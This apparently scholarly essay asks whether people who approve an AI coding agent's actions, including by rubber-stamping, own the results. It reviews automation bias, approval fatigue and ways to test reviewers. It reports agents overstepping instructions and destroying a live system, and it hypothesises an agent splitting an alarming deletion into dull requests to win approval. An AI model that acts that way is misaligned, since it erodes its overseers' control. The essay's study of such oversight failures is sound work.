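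However, permitting an act doesn't by itself make it one's own. A landlord who lets a tenant keep a dog isn't keeping a dog, because the tenant acts for the tenant's own purposes. The merchant's representative, by contrast, acts for the merchant. Hobbes's phrase "commission, or license" could cover both cases, but only the merchant owns what the other person does. Maya's approval is more like the merchant's, because the coding agent is working on a task she gave it. If the agent asked to install a program unrelated to that task, her approval would be more like the landlord's.

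Hobbes also traces authority back to whoever holds the right to act, and the data belongs to Maya's employer. So in his terms Maya is an actor too, and the company is the author of whatever she approves within the limits of her job.

The coding agent's role is less clear. Hobbes says that an inanimate thing, such as a bridge, can have a representative but cannot be an author, so it cannot authorise anyone. He doesn't consider inanimate actors. When a human actor only pretends to have authority, Hobbes holds the actor to the agreement, since there is no other author. If software exceeds its authority and cannot be bound in this way, then under his scheme the act has no author unless someone adopts it afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

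### Choosing from the agent's agenda

Maya says yes or no to what the agent proposes, but one might object that the important choices came earlier. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the options people face are not neutral, because institutions have already shaped which of them look realistic, responsible or risky.

Walton (2026), who runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, makes a similar argument in *The Decision No One Authored* about a recruiter much like Susan. She can override an AI system's ranking at any point, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off. But the firm set the system to predict "high performers" from its old hiring records, and she has never considered whether that is a good measure of merit. Walton concludes that the recruiter controls the decision but is not its author. To be its author,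 she would have to exercise judgement over the system's purposes and the standards its outputs must meet, as well as over whether to accept the outputs.

A limited set of options doesn't usually stop a choice from being one's own. A juror can only find a defendant guilty or not guilty, on charges that a prosecutor chose, but the verdict still expresses the juror's view of the evidence. Fischer cites John Locke's example of a man who decides to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. He stays voluntarily, although he could not have left.

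Narrowing the options can even help the approver choose. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* argues that recommender systems can increase people's control over their decisions by filtering information, but can also reduce it by restricting what people are free to do. If the agent searches thousands of folders and finds the one worth clearing, Maya has fewer options but a better basis for choosing.

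The person who approves a method has often chosen the goal as well. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants in AI-assisted projects who had proposed each option and who had selected it. For methods and parameters, the most common pattern was for AI to propose and a human to select (55.4% of decisions). Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. These figures are self-reported and don't show how carefully participants chose, but they suggest that Maya's case is typical. She wanted the old test data gone, and the agent worked out how to remove it.

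Still, the objection is partly right. When Maya approves the deletion, she judges it acceptable, but she may never have thought of archiving the data. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that reasons do not always favour a single option. If deleting and archiving are equally reasonable, Maya's reasons explain why she accepted the deletion, but not why the data was deleted instead of archived. That happened because the agent proposed deletion. To make that choice hers too, she would have to ask for the alternatives and compare them.

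Grigorev did have an alternative to compare, since the agent was already deleting components one by one. But he didn't know that destroying everything would include his live system.

### What the description leaves out

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, explains that people always consent to something under a description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to its logical implications, consequences or more specific features. A patient may agree to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean. O'Neill says that this patient has not consented to receiving the bad news. If the description is wrong or leaves out too much, the consent may not justify the act.

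Suppose someone had mistakenly put the only copy of a real customer's order in the old test data. By Davidson's test, Maya deleted the order. But she didn't consent to deleting it, and its loss doesn't express her judgement about anything. So she can do something without owning it in either of these further senses.

It is harder to say whether she had control over the loss. Todd and Tognazzini describe a man called Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see this about yours. His deliberation responds to reasons in nearly every other case, so he seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. Yet it seems unfair to hold him responsible when he could not recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory must at least require that people can recognise the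 actual reason against what they do.

Maya is missing a fact, whereas Tony has a blind spot, and Fischer treats knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility. The revised requirement is still useful here because it focuses on this particular command rather than on how carefully Maya reviews commands in general. She could have found the order by looking if it was in a folder named after the customer, but even a careful check might have missed it if it was in a file labelled as test data.

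On O'Neill's argument, approval can still have value even though every description leaves something out. Maya's screen, for example, doesn't show which disk holds the data. O'Neill acknowledges in a later article, *Some limits of informed consent*, that wholly specific consent is an illusion. On this account, consent procedures are meant to limit deception and coercion, so they should let people control how much information they receive and withdraw consent they have already given. For Maya, this means an accurate description and a way to look further, such as a list of the affected files. Withdrawal is harder to provide, because she can't undo a finished deletion unless someone has kept a copy.

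Hobbes's account also allows for missing details. He says that an actor's authority extends "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". Authority to clear old test data includes clearing it from whichever disk it is on, but not deleting a customer's order stored in the same place.

### What the approver owns

Maya's considered approval makes the deletion her own act under the description she had in mind when she weighed it. This may be more detailed than the one on her screen. Her screen shows "clear old test data", but she has read the command, so she approves removing test data more than ninety days old from a particular database. She could have stopped the deletion, and would have if she'd had a good reason. She also agreed with the choices she could see in the command, and the agent ran it for her with her permission.

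The more carefully an approver examines a proposed action, the more of the result is her own doing. If she notices that the proposed deletion will break a colleague's test and approves it anyway, she has also weighed and permitted breaking the test, even if she regrets it. If she had never noticed, that part of the result would not be her own doing in the same way.

An approver who thinks carefully may still lack control, judgement or authorisation. If Maya would rather archive the data but approves the deletion because her manager prefers it, she controls and authorises it, but the judgement that deleting is better is her manager's. If she has a veto and lets the countdown run out because she agrees with the command, she has control and the judgement is hers, but it is less clear that she has authorised anything. O'Neill warns against treating silence as consent, because people also stay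 silent when they haven't noticed what is happening or fear the consequences of objecting.

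## How often do people approve without judging, and how can one tell?

Maya's approval can express her judgement only if she made one. Long before coding agents existed, psychologists found that people often accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, even when it is wrong, a tendency they call automation bias.

In an early experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. These people did worse at monitoring than those without it. They made errors of omission, missing events that the computer failed to point out, and errors of commission, doing what it recommended even though their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. Someone who approves an AI agent's bad command also makes an error of commission,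 and someone who assumes that the agent will always ask before doing anything dangerous risks an error of omission.

Raja Parasuraman, who helped devise the scale of automation that includes approval and veto levels, reviewed this research with Dietrich Manzey in 2010. They traced both automation bias and complacency, the habit of not watching a system that usually works, to the way people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Experts and novices are prone to both problems. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

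Unlike a rubber-stamper, someone with automation bias may examine a proposal and still give the machine's recommendation too much weight. Approving a proposal unchecked can also be warranted deference rather than a mistake. If Maya has good evidence that the agent handles a certain kind of command reliably, she can accept those commands without checking each one and save her attention for the rest.

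### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, which makes careful approval harder over time.

People approve without judging partly out of habit. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission and nearly every request is harmless, clicking becomes automatic, which engineers call approval fatigue. After forty harmless requests, Maya has reason to expect that the forty-first will be harmless too.

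Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal. To supervise well, she would have to judge each step as an expert, keep track of the agent's plan and anticipate side effects, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. Developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

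Anchoring adds to the effect of workload. People are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own, and reviewers at an approval gate normally see the agent's answer first.

Loss of skill takes longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency in which they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who use AI agents. A developer who no longer writes commands may get worse at spotting a bad one, and a beginner may never learn to spot one.

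People may also pay less attention because it no longer seems worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less incentive to pay attention as an AI system improves. A very good system can therefore lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one that keeps people alert.

Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could affect how agents are trained. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and count users' approvals as a sign of success. If tired approvers accept whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, oversimplified summaries, which make further careless approvals more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not an observed effect.

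Their paper is a review and an argument, and some of its evidence is indirect. For example, they cite developers' own reports of losing focus, and signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help, which is a different activity from approving commands. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This explains why approving is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about practice and training better supports the pessimistic view.

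### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on approval fatigue. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

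Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since each tester saw one planted command, these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been faster clickers from the start. Still, we would expect a fall of this size from habituation.

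Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) replaces the human approver. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and let through only 6 that they had stopped. Requiring both checks would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

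In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so users as a group are evidently willing to refuse. A plan is easier to read than a command, and users usually have opinions about how they want the work done. The difference in attention may be smaller than the gap suggests, though, because plans may contain more to object to.

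Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used the mode that skips permission checks, as Grigorev did, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The experiment's main weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no customer records to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Maya has more reason to read what she approves. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, so it is hard to say how far 13.6% is from the rate in real work.

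Anthropic has some evidence from real work, drawn from sessions that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, including how risky their work was.

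The company also had an interest in the result. It used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, and it advertises that business customers who use the mode get more work done. The comparison is with typical clicking, not careful review. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The post warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still recommends that people review such changes themselves. A command that could delete a company's customer records is one such change.

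### Reasons that persuade

Maya's screen shows only a short description of each command. Adding the agent's reasons might not help her judge better. An experiment led by researchers at Harvard Business School suggests that reasons can make people more compliant without making them more accurate.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 real entries to a health equity competition. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI help, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and a recommendation with a written rationale.

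Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On objective criteria, which concern checkable facts, including a rationale with the AI's recommendation made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, evaluators followed a recommendation with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than one without. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

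*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the experiment, analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation. They also made better decisions than those working alone, but the rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports on a 2026 version of the research. This version, however, found that the bare recommendations improved decisions and the rationales did not, partly because evaluators with rationales wrongly rejected more entries. These evaluators also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against bad advice.

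The researchers measured quality by comparing the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel, but on a subjective criterion, disagreeing with the panel is not always a mistake. The study also used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer model might give better reasons, but it might also write more persuasively, and GPT-4's rationales were already plausible text that did not necessarily reflect how it had reached its recommendation.

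However, when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they were shown a rationale. A rationale may give an attentive reader something specific to check. Or these evaluators may have already disagreed with the AI and been looking for support.

Other experiments give mixed results. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that narrative explanations made people rely on AI somewhat more without making them more accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, though the margin of error extends to no effect. The paper cautions that this does not show that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect. When most of the advice is right,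 people can improve their score just by following it more often.

An eye-tracking experiment suggests that explanations might distract people from what they are approving. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users looked more at the AI's explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be deciding on. They valued the explanations, but did not accept significantly more or less of the advice. If Maya spends her time reading a well-written account of why the test data is obsolete, she may never look at which database the command names.

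### Judging first, and judging anyway

Another proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, so that it cannot anchor them. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or designing tasks so that people have to think them through. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance on AI. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tried it with an AI system that got steadily worse.

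The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before judging. The other half judged first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and never in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken.

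Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. By then the AI was always wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by contradicting it. They followed it about 42% of the time. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

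Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of those who judged first did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, but they grew less confident in them, and some gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. They had formed their own judgements, so they were not rubber-stamping.

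With only 24 people in each group, the experiment is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it does harm. It was also artificial, because the participants had no patient in front of them and the system failed faster and more completely than most real systems would. The researchers can't say whether the wrong answers or the mismatched displays mattered more in the last block.

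In the first block, the participants would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. The AI was right 90% of the time and they were right about 81%, so some of their corrections must have replaced right answers with wrong ones. Whether an approver should defer depends on how reliable the system is at that moment, which most of these participants failed to notice.

Timely warnings can help people resist bad advice from an AI. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants talked to an AI that steered them towards particular choices. They followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time when warnings appeared at the relevant moment. In one scenario, half of the unassisted participants chose a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those given warnings. The participants did not get better at flagging manipulation,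 though, and none of the other aids tested, including warnings combined with cognitive forcing, significantly reduced how often people followed the advice.

AI advice can replace people's own thinking, but comments from a few study participants suggest that it can also occasionally make people more careful. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven of the 158 participants who left comments wrote that the AI's advice had led them to think harder about a case or reconsider it. One felt as if somebody were watching and judging the decision.

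### Why a high approval rate proves little

An employer can easily calculate how often Maya approves, but can learn almost nothing from that rate about how carefully she reads.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's proposals are bad, and that two approvers each refuse 3% of the good ones, perhaps because they misread them or want something slightly different. One approver catches 13.6% of the bad proposals, like Anthropic's testers, and the other catches 89%, like the classifier. The first approver's overall approval rate is

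0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.864 = 0.969, or 96.9%,

and the second's is

0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.961, or 96.1%.

The table shows the outcomes for 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad. It adds a third approver, who reads nothing and refuses 3.1% of proposals at random.

| Approver | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 13.6% of bad proposals | about 14 | 297 | 96.9% |
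| Catches 89% of bad proposals | 89 | 297 | 96.1% |
| Refuses 3.1% at random | about 3 | about 307 | 96.9% |

The careless approver lets through 86 bad proposals and the careful one lets through 11, but their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. By the usual statistical standards, an employer would need roughly nine thousand decisions from each to detect that difference in approval rates reliably. The random refuser has the same approval rate as the careless approver.

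The approval rate also depends on how often the agent proposes bad actions. If only one proposal in a thousand is bad, an approver who catches 89% of the bad ones will approve 96.9% of all proposals, the same rate as the careless approver in the table. Comparing Maya's rate with that of a colleague who uses a safer agent would therefore be unfair.

Anthropic treats its 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but users would also approve 97% of proposals if the other 3% were bad and they rejected only those. The planted command is much better evidence, because the experimenters knew the right answer.

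### Better signs of a real approval

Whether an approver is rubber-stamping depends on what they would have done if the proposal had been different. The most direct test is to change the proposal. If Maya's employer planted ten dangerous commands among her prompts over several weeks, an approver like Anthropic's testers would stop one or two of them, and an approver as good as the classifier would stop about nine. The difference would be clear after ten decisions instead of nine thousand.

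Neely (2026) recommends this test to executives in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound experiment. Neely argues that a company that can't show that its reviewers catch errors does not have a human in the loop. Under Baum and Laux's causal definition, such a company does have a human in the loop, though not necessarily an overseer.

Planted errors have to vary in difficulty. If Maya approves a command that plainly erases the live database, she probably wasn't reading, but she may carefully read a command with a single wrong character in a long file path and still miss the error. The errors also have to be harmless if approved, which Anthropic ensured by changing only the text on the screen. Approvers who know about the practice may start to look for things that resemble a test, although many employers would welcome closer reading as a side effect.

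The time an approval takes is easier to record. Nobody can understand a fifty-line script in two seconds, so a very fast approval of something long is good evidence that the approver did not read it. A slow approval is weak evidence that they did, because they may have been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at patterns instead of single times. If Maya spends no longer on complicated commands than on simple ones, or if her reviews get shorter while her approval rate stays the same, her attention may be slipping, or she may have become quicker with experience. Planted errors could help show which.

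Edits are better evidence of judgment than refusals. To change the cut-off in a command from ninety days to sixty, Maya must have found the number and formed an opinion about it. A refusal takes only a click, and the reviewer in the table who refuses at random also produces many of them. Requests for more information are useful evidence too, especially if they become more frequent as the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing.

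One can also ask an approver for reasons. If the agent has supplied a rationale, though, Maya can repeat it without having thought about it, and the Harvard results suggest that a fluent rationale may be what persuaded her. It is better to ask about something the description leaves out, such as which database the command affects or what would have made her refuse. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking approvers such questions at high-stakes moments, before the action goes ahead. An answer given then is better evidence than one given after the records are gone, when she has an obvious motive to find a justification.

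Having approvers judge first may be more useful for measuring the problem than it was for fixing it, because it records what they thought before they saw the agent's answer. In the heart-sound experiment, that record showed that participants could still classify the sounds and that the AI had led them to abandon correct answers. A company could use the same method on a sample of decisions to find out how often its approvers change their minds and whether they are right to do so.

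*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a draft framework for banks and their regulators that would make a system's official classification depend on evidence of how people review its proposals. At one of its levels of autonomy, a person must approve every important action the agent takes. To claim this level, a bank has to show from its logs that reviewers take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. Having an approve button in the software isn't enough. The framework also suggests periodically injecting wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, the system moves up to the next level of autonomy, where the agent handles the whole task and the person is only a fallback.

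Any of these measures can become unreliable once people's jobs depend on it. An approver who must spend thirty seconds on every prompt can wait without reading, and one who must refuse 5% of proposals can pick them at random. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring approvers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to rate staff instead of improving oversight. Planted errors are harder to game than minimum review times or quotas, since the easiest way to catch them is to read the proposals.

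An approver can fail a test without having been careless. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four things a clinician needs to oversee an AI system: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. If Maya gets two hundred prompts an hour, or her manager complains whenever she holds up the agent, a low catch rate may be due more to her working conditions than to her, which affects whether anyone should blame her.

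Most of these tests also measure an approver's habits, and good habits don't guarantee that she judged a particular proposal. Maya might catch nine planted errors out of ten and still have clicked through the command that deleted the customer records. For a single approval, it is easier to prove that she was careless than that she was careful. If the log shows that she approved the command after one second without opening it, she can't have weighed it, however good her record is, but if she had it open for a minute, she may have been checking the database name or thinking about something else.

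## Is a rubber-stamped outcome still the approver's act?

Suppose Maya has already approved fifty-nine prompts today, and the sixtieth is for the command that deletes the customer records. She clicks to approve it within a second, without reading the command or the words "clear old test data". The agent then runs exactly the command on her screen.

By Davidson's test, the deletion is still Maya's action because she clicked "approve" intentionally, though the deletion itself was unintentional. The same would be true if she had spent ten minutes checking the command and misread one character in a file path.

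That verdict is partly right. Maya's finger didn't slip, nobody jogged her hand, and there was a reject button next to the one she pressed. But the test gives the same result for her and the careful Maya, so it leaves out a lot. Some philosophers think theories like Davidson's leave out the agent altogether.

### A click with nobody behind it

*What Happens When Someone Acts?* (Velleman, 1992) objects that in the causal theory of action, desires and beliefs cause intentions, and intentions cause movements, while the person does nothing. In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. The man later realises that his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship weeks earlier, before they met. His own desires and beliefs caused what he said, but he may feel that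 it was his resentment speaking.

Velleman still thinks the man did something. Jennifer Hornsby explains in *Agency and Alienation* that he accepts the causal theory for such cases, and for an addict who injects heroin while knowing it would be better to resist. These cases only fall short of what he calls agency "par excellence", in which the person really takes part. For Velleman, taking part depends on a further motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever other motives seem to provide the strongest reasons.

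In *Discussion on the Possibility of Practical Reason*, a later reply to critics, Velleman argues that Davidson conflated being moved by a desire and belief with responding to something as a justification. Someone can be moved to act without acting for any reason.

Maya's sixtieth click fits this description fairly well. She clicks because she wants the prompt off her screen, not because anything about the data strikes her as a reason to delete it. On this view, she is closer to a conduit for the agent's proposal. Frankfurt's idea of guidance supports the same conclusion, because she can stop the command but, unlike his coasting driver, is not ready to.

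But Maya does have a reason to click, because she wants to get on with her work. She takes part in the clicking but not in choosing what to delete. If she disowned the click and blamed her impatience, her manager would reasonably take this as an excuse.

Hornsby rejects Velleman's problem. An action is a person's doing something, so finding the action is already finding the person, and there is no need to look for her among her mental states. On Hornsby's account, someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to, she exercises her capacity to raise it in trying, and it goes up because she tries. By that standard, Maya's click is fully her own action. She also has a capacity to assess commands, which she didn't use. A conduit has no such capacity, so comparing her to one makes her sound more helpless than she was.

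Davidson and Velleman disagree less about Maya than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several levels of action, from activity directed at a goal up to "full-blooded" agency, which some philosophers explain as acting on a desire that one identifies with. Davidson's test sets a lower threshold than Velleman's, so Maya can pass the first and fail the second. That would mean she deleted the records without deciding to.

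### Acting for someone else

If Maya is something like a conduit, we can ask whose purposes she is serving. We usually explain what people do by their own purposes and reasons, but Lusson (2021) argues that some explanations also appeal to those of others around them. In Lusson's terms, a person acts vicariously when she responds to the demand of another agent who knew that the demand was likely to succeed. If a recruit digs a trench where a sergeant points, for example, we have to ask about the sergeant's plan to learn why the trench faces north, even though the recruit is the one digging.

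Maya's click seems similar. If a colleague asks why the command named that database, the explanation is the coding agent's task and the step it had reached, not anything in her mind.

However, a permission prompt is not obviously a demand, since it is a question and the user can answer "no". After fifty-nine approvals, Maya may respond to it as if it were a demand, but only out of habit.

It is harder to say whether the coding agent knew she would probably approve. Its language model works from a record of the session. If that record shows fifty-nine approvals and no refusals, the model could probably predict the sixtieth. Someone who thinks knowledge is reliable information a system can use may say the agent knew, while someone who thinks it requires conscious belief will probably disagree.

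We may not need to settle that dispute, because it also matters whether the request depends on that knowledge. The sergeant gives the order because recruits usually obey, and would try something else if they didn't. This is presumably why Lusson includes the condition. At a typical approval gate, a rule in the software around the model holds back certain commands until someone answers. The same prompt would have appeared if Maya had refused the previous fifty-nine, so even if the model could predict her answer, the request doesn't depend on the prediction.

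A different agent would be more like the sergeant if it split one alarming deletion into ten dull ones because people tend to approve dull requests. Its expectation of success would then shape what it asked for. Training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it, if developers reward agents for getting approvals. By approving these requests, Maya would serve the system's purposes much as the recruit serves the sergeant's, even if the system isn't conscious.

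Lusson's definition requires the same party to make the demand and know that it will probably succeed. The company that makes an agent may also know that users approve nearly everything, as Anthropic does, but it didn't ask for this deletion, and its approval step lets users refuse.

Even if Maya's click were vicarious, it would still be hers, just as the recruit still digs the trench. Story argues in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency* that when one person's intentions and reasons guide and sustain another's activity, some of the resulting actions are in an important sense attributable to both, with no sharp line between them. In Maya's case the guidance is also circular, because she gave the coding agent its task. The purpose of her click traces back through the agent to her own wish to tidy up the system, which never included deleting customer records.

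### Changing gear

People do many things without thinking, and we don't usually doubt that they did them. A driver who changes gear while talking to a passenger has still changed gear. *Habits in action* (Pollard, 2002) describes habitual action as behaviour that is repeated, automatic (involving no deliberation or trying), and something the person is responsible for because they control it. By the same reasoning, Maya's approval seems to be her own act, even if she gave it without thinking.

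Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, gives an example closer to approving. A university department is about to give one of its own graduates a permanent job, and some members worry that this will become a habit. They fear that the department will stop considering the merits of outsiders, not that it will appoint its own students without choosing to. Similarly, an approver who rubber-stamps proposals still chooses to approve them, but has stopped considering whether to reject them.

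Owens distinguishes habits of this kind from automatic routines, such as probing a gap in your teeth with your tongue. A habit in Owens's sense starts with repeated choices, and a person acts on it freely because they can control whether to do so by judging whether the habit is good. Maya's clicking started with such choices, since she read her first few prompts and chose to approve them. But she may well think that approving commands unread is a bad habit and do it anyway.

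In that case her click looks like weakness of will. Davidson argued in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) that people who act against their better judgement still act intentionally and for a reason. Maya clicks because it saves time, but she has no reason to act on that rather than on her better reason to read the command. The click is still her intentional action, though she may find it hard to make sense of afterwards.

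By Anscombe's test, people do something intentionally only if they know that they are doing it, and why, without having to observe themselves. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, use this test to argue that people do many habitual acts for reasons, even without deliberating beforehand. A cook who reaches for an onion can say that she is chopping onions to make risotto. Someone who leans on a doorbell without noticing can't say why she is ringing it, because she didn't know that she was.

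If we interrupted Maya and asked why she was clicking, she could say that she wanted the agent to carry on. If we asked why she was deleting those files, she would have to ask which files we meant. Her click is intentional, but the deletion, like the ringing of the doorbell, is not. The careful Maya could also have told us which files she was deleting and why nobody needed them.

Changing gear differs from this because a skilled driver does it without deliberating, but in response to the engine labouring on a hill or a bend coming up. Kalis and Ometto contrast flexible habits, such as a basketball player's constant adjustments to the game, with inflexible ones that a cue sets off whatever the person's current goal. As an example of an inflexible habit, they retell a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation. Romdenh-Romluc's *Force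 of Habit* gives a milder example of cycling to a picnic on a Saturday, starting to daydream and turning off along the usual route to work.

Maya's habit is more like the soldiers' than the driver's. A box with a button triggers it, and the box looks much the same whichever database the command names. The habit also developed differently from the driver's. A learner who mistimes a gear change hears the gearbox grind and adjusts. An approver who clicks without reading nearly always gets the same result as one who reads, because nearly all the proposals are harmless. Practice makes her faster but no better at spotting a bad command.

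But some approvers have better habits. An engineer with twenty years of database work may approve prompts quickly and still stop at the name of a live server. The engineer doesn't deliberate about the commands they approve, but would have stopped some others, so they respond to the proposals much as the driver responds to the road. These approvals are closer to considered approval than to rubber-stamping, at least for the dangers the engineer has learned to notice. Such a habit might not have helped Grigorev, who saw the word "destroy" and thought it made sense.

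### The decision to stop reading

Another reply is that Maya's act came before the sixtieth click. Around the tenth prompt, she may have decided to approve whatever the agent proposed for the rest of the afternoon. If so, perhaps that decision was her real act, and the later clicks only carried it out.

Owens's account of policies partly supports this reply. A policy is an intention to do a type of thing in certain circumstances, such as going for a run every lunchtime. The runner adopts it for reasons but doesn't have to weigh them again each day, which saves effort and makes it easier to resist lunch. Today's run makes sense because of the earlier decision, even if the runner no longer remembers the reasons for it.

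Some software lets people make standing decisions explicitly. When Maya clicks "don't ask again" for a type of command, she approves future commands of that type, so there are no later clicks to examine. Grigorev made a broader standing decision when he chose a mode that skips permission checks.

Often, though, nobody made such a decision. Owens describes someone who goes for a walk on Monday because it is sunny, on Tuesday as a distraction from work and on Wednesday to get away from a family row. By Friday the walker has a habit without ever having adopted a policy. Similarly, Maya may have approved one command because she had read it, the next because it looked similar and another because she was late for a meeting. It would be wrong to credit her afterwards with a general decision to trust the agent.

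Even following a real policy takes some attention. Owens's runner should ignore a summer shower but reconsider in a tropical storm. Someone who takes up running to live longer, and then learns that it is more likely to cause a seizure, can't sensibly keep running just because that is their policy. A good policy saves people from deliberating about minor inconveniences but leaves them able to notice emergencies.

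Someone who approves commands unread loses that ability. Unlike the runner, who can see the storm, Maya won't find out that the command names the live database until it has run. Her policy makes sense only if something else guards against the emergency, such as a separate safety check, a reliable backup or a restriction that keeps the agent away from live data.

Maya's standing decision to approve everything also differs from a decision to delete the customer records. She judges that the agent is safe enough, or that reading isn't worth the trouble, but not that anyone should delete the records. Similarly, someone who lends a friend a car for a month has made a decision about the friend and the car, but not about each journey. Maya is more involved than the lender, because each command still needs her click, but her decision was to take a risk.

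### Four kinds of unexamined approval

The same one-second click can come from different states of mind. So far Maya has been clicking out of habit, hardly taking in the prompts. She could instead be clicking because she has no time to read them, has good reason to trust the agent, or doesn't care what it does.

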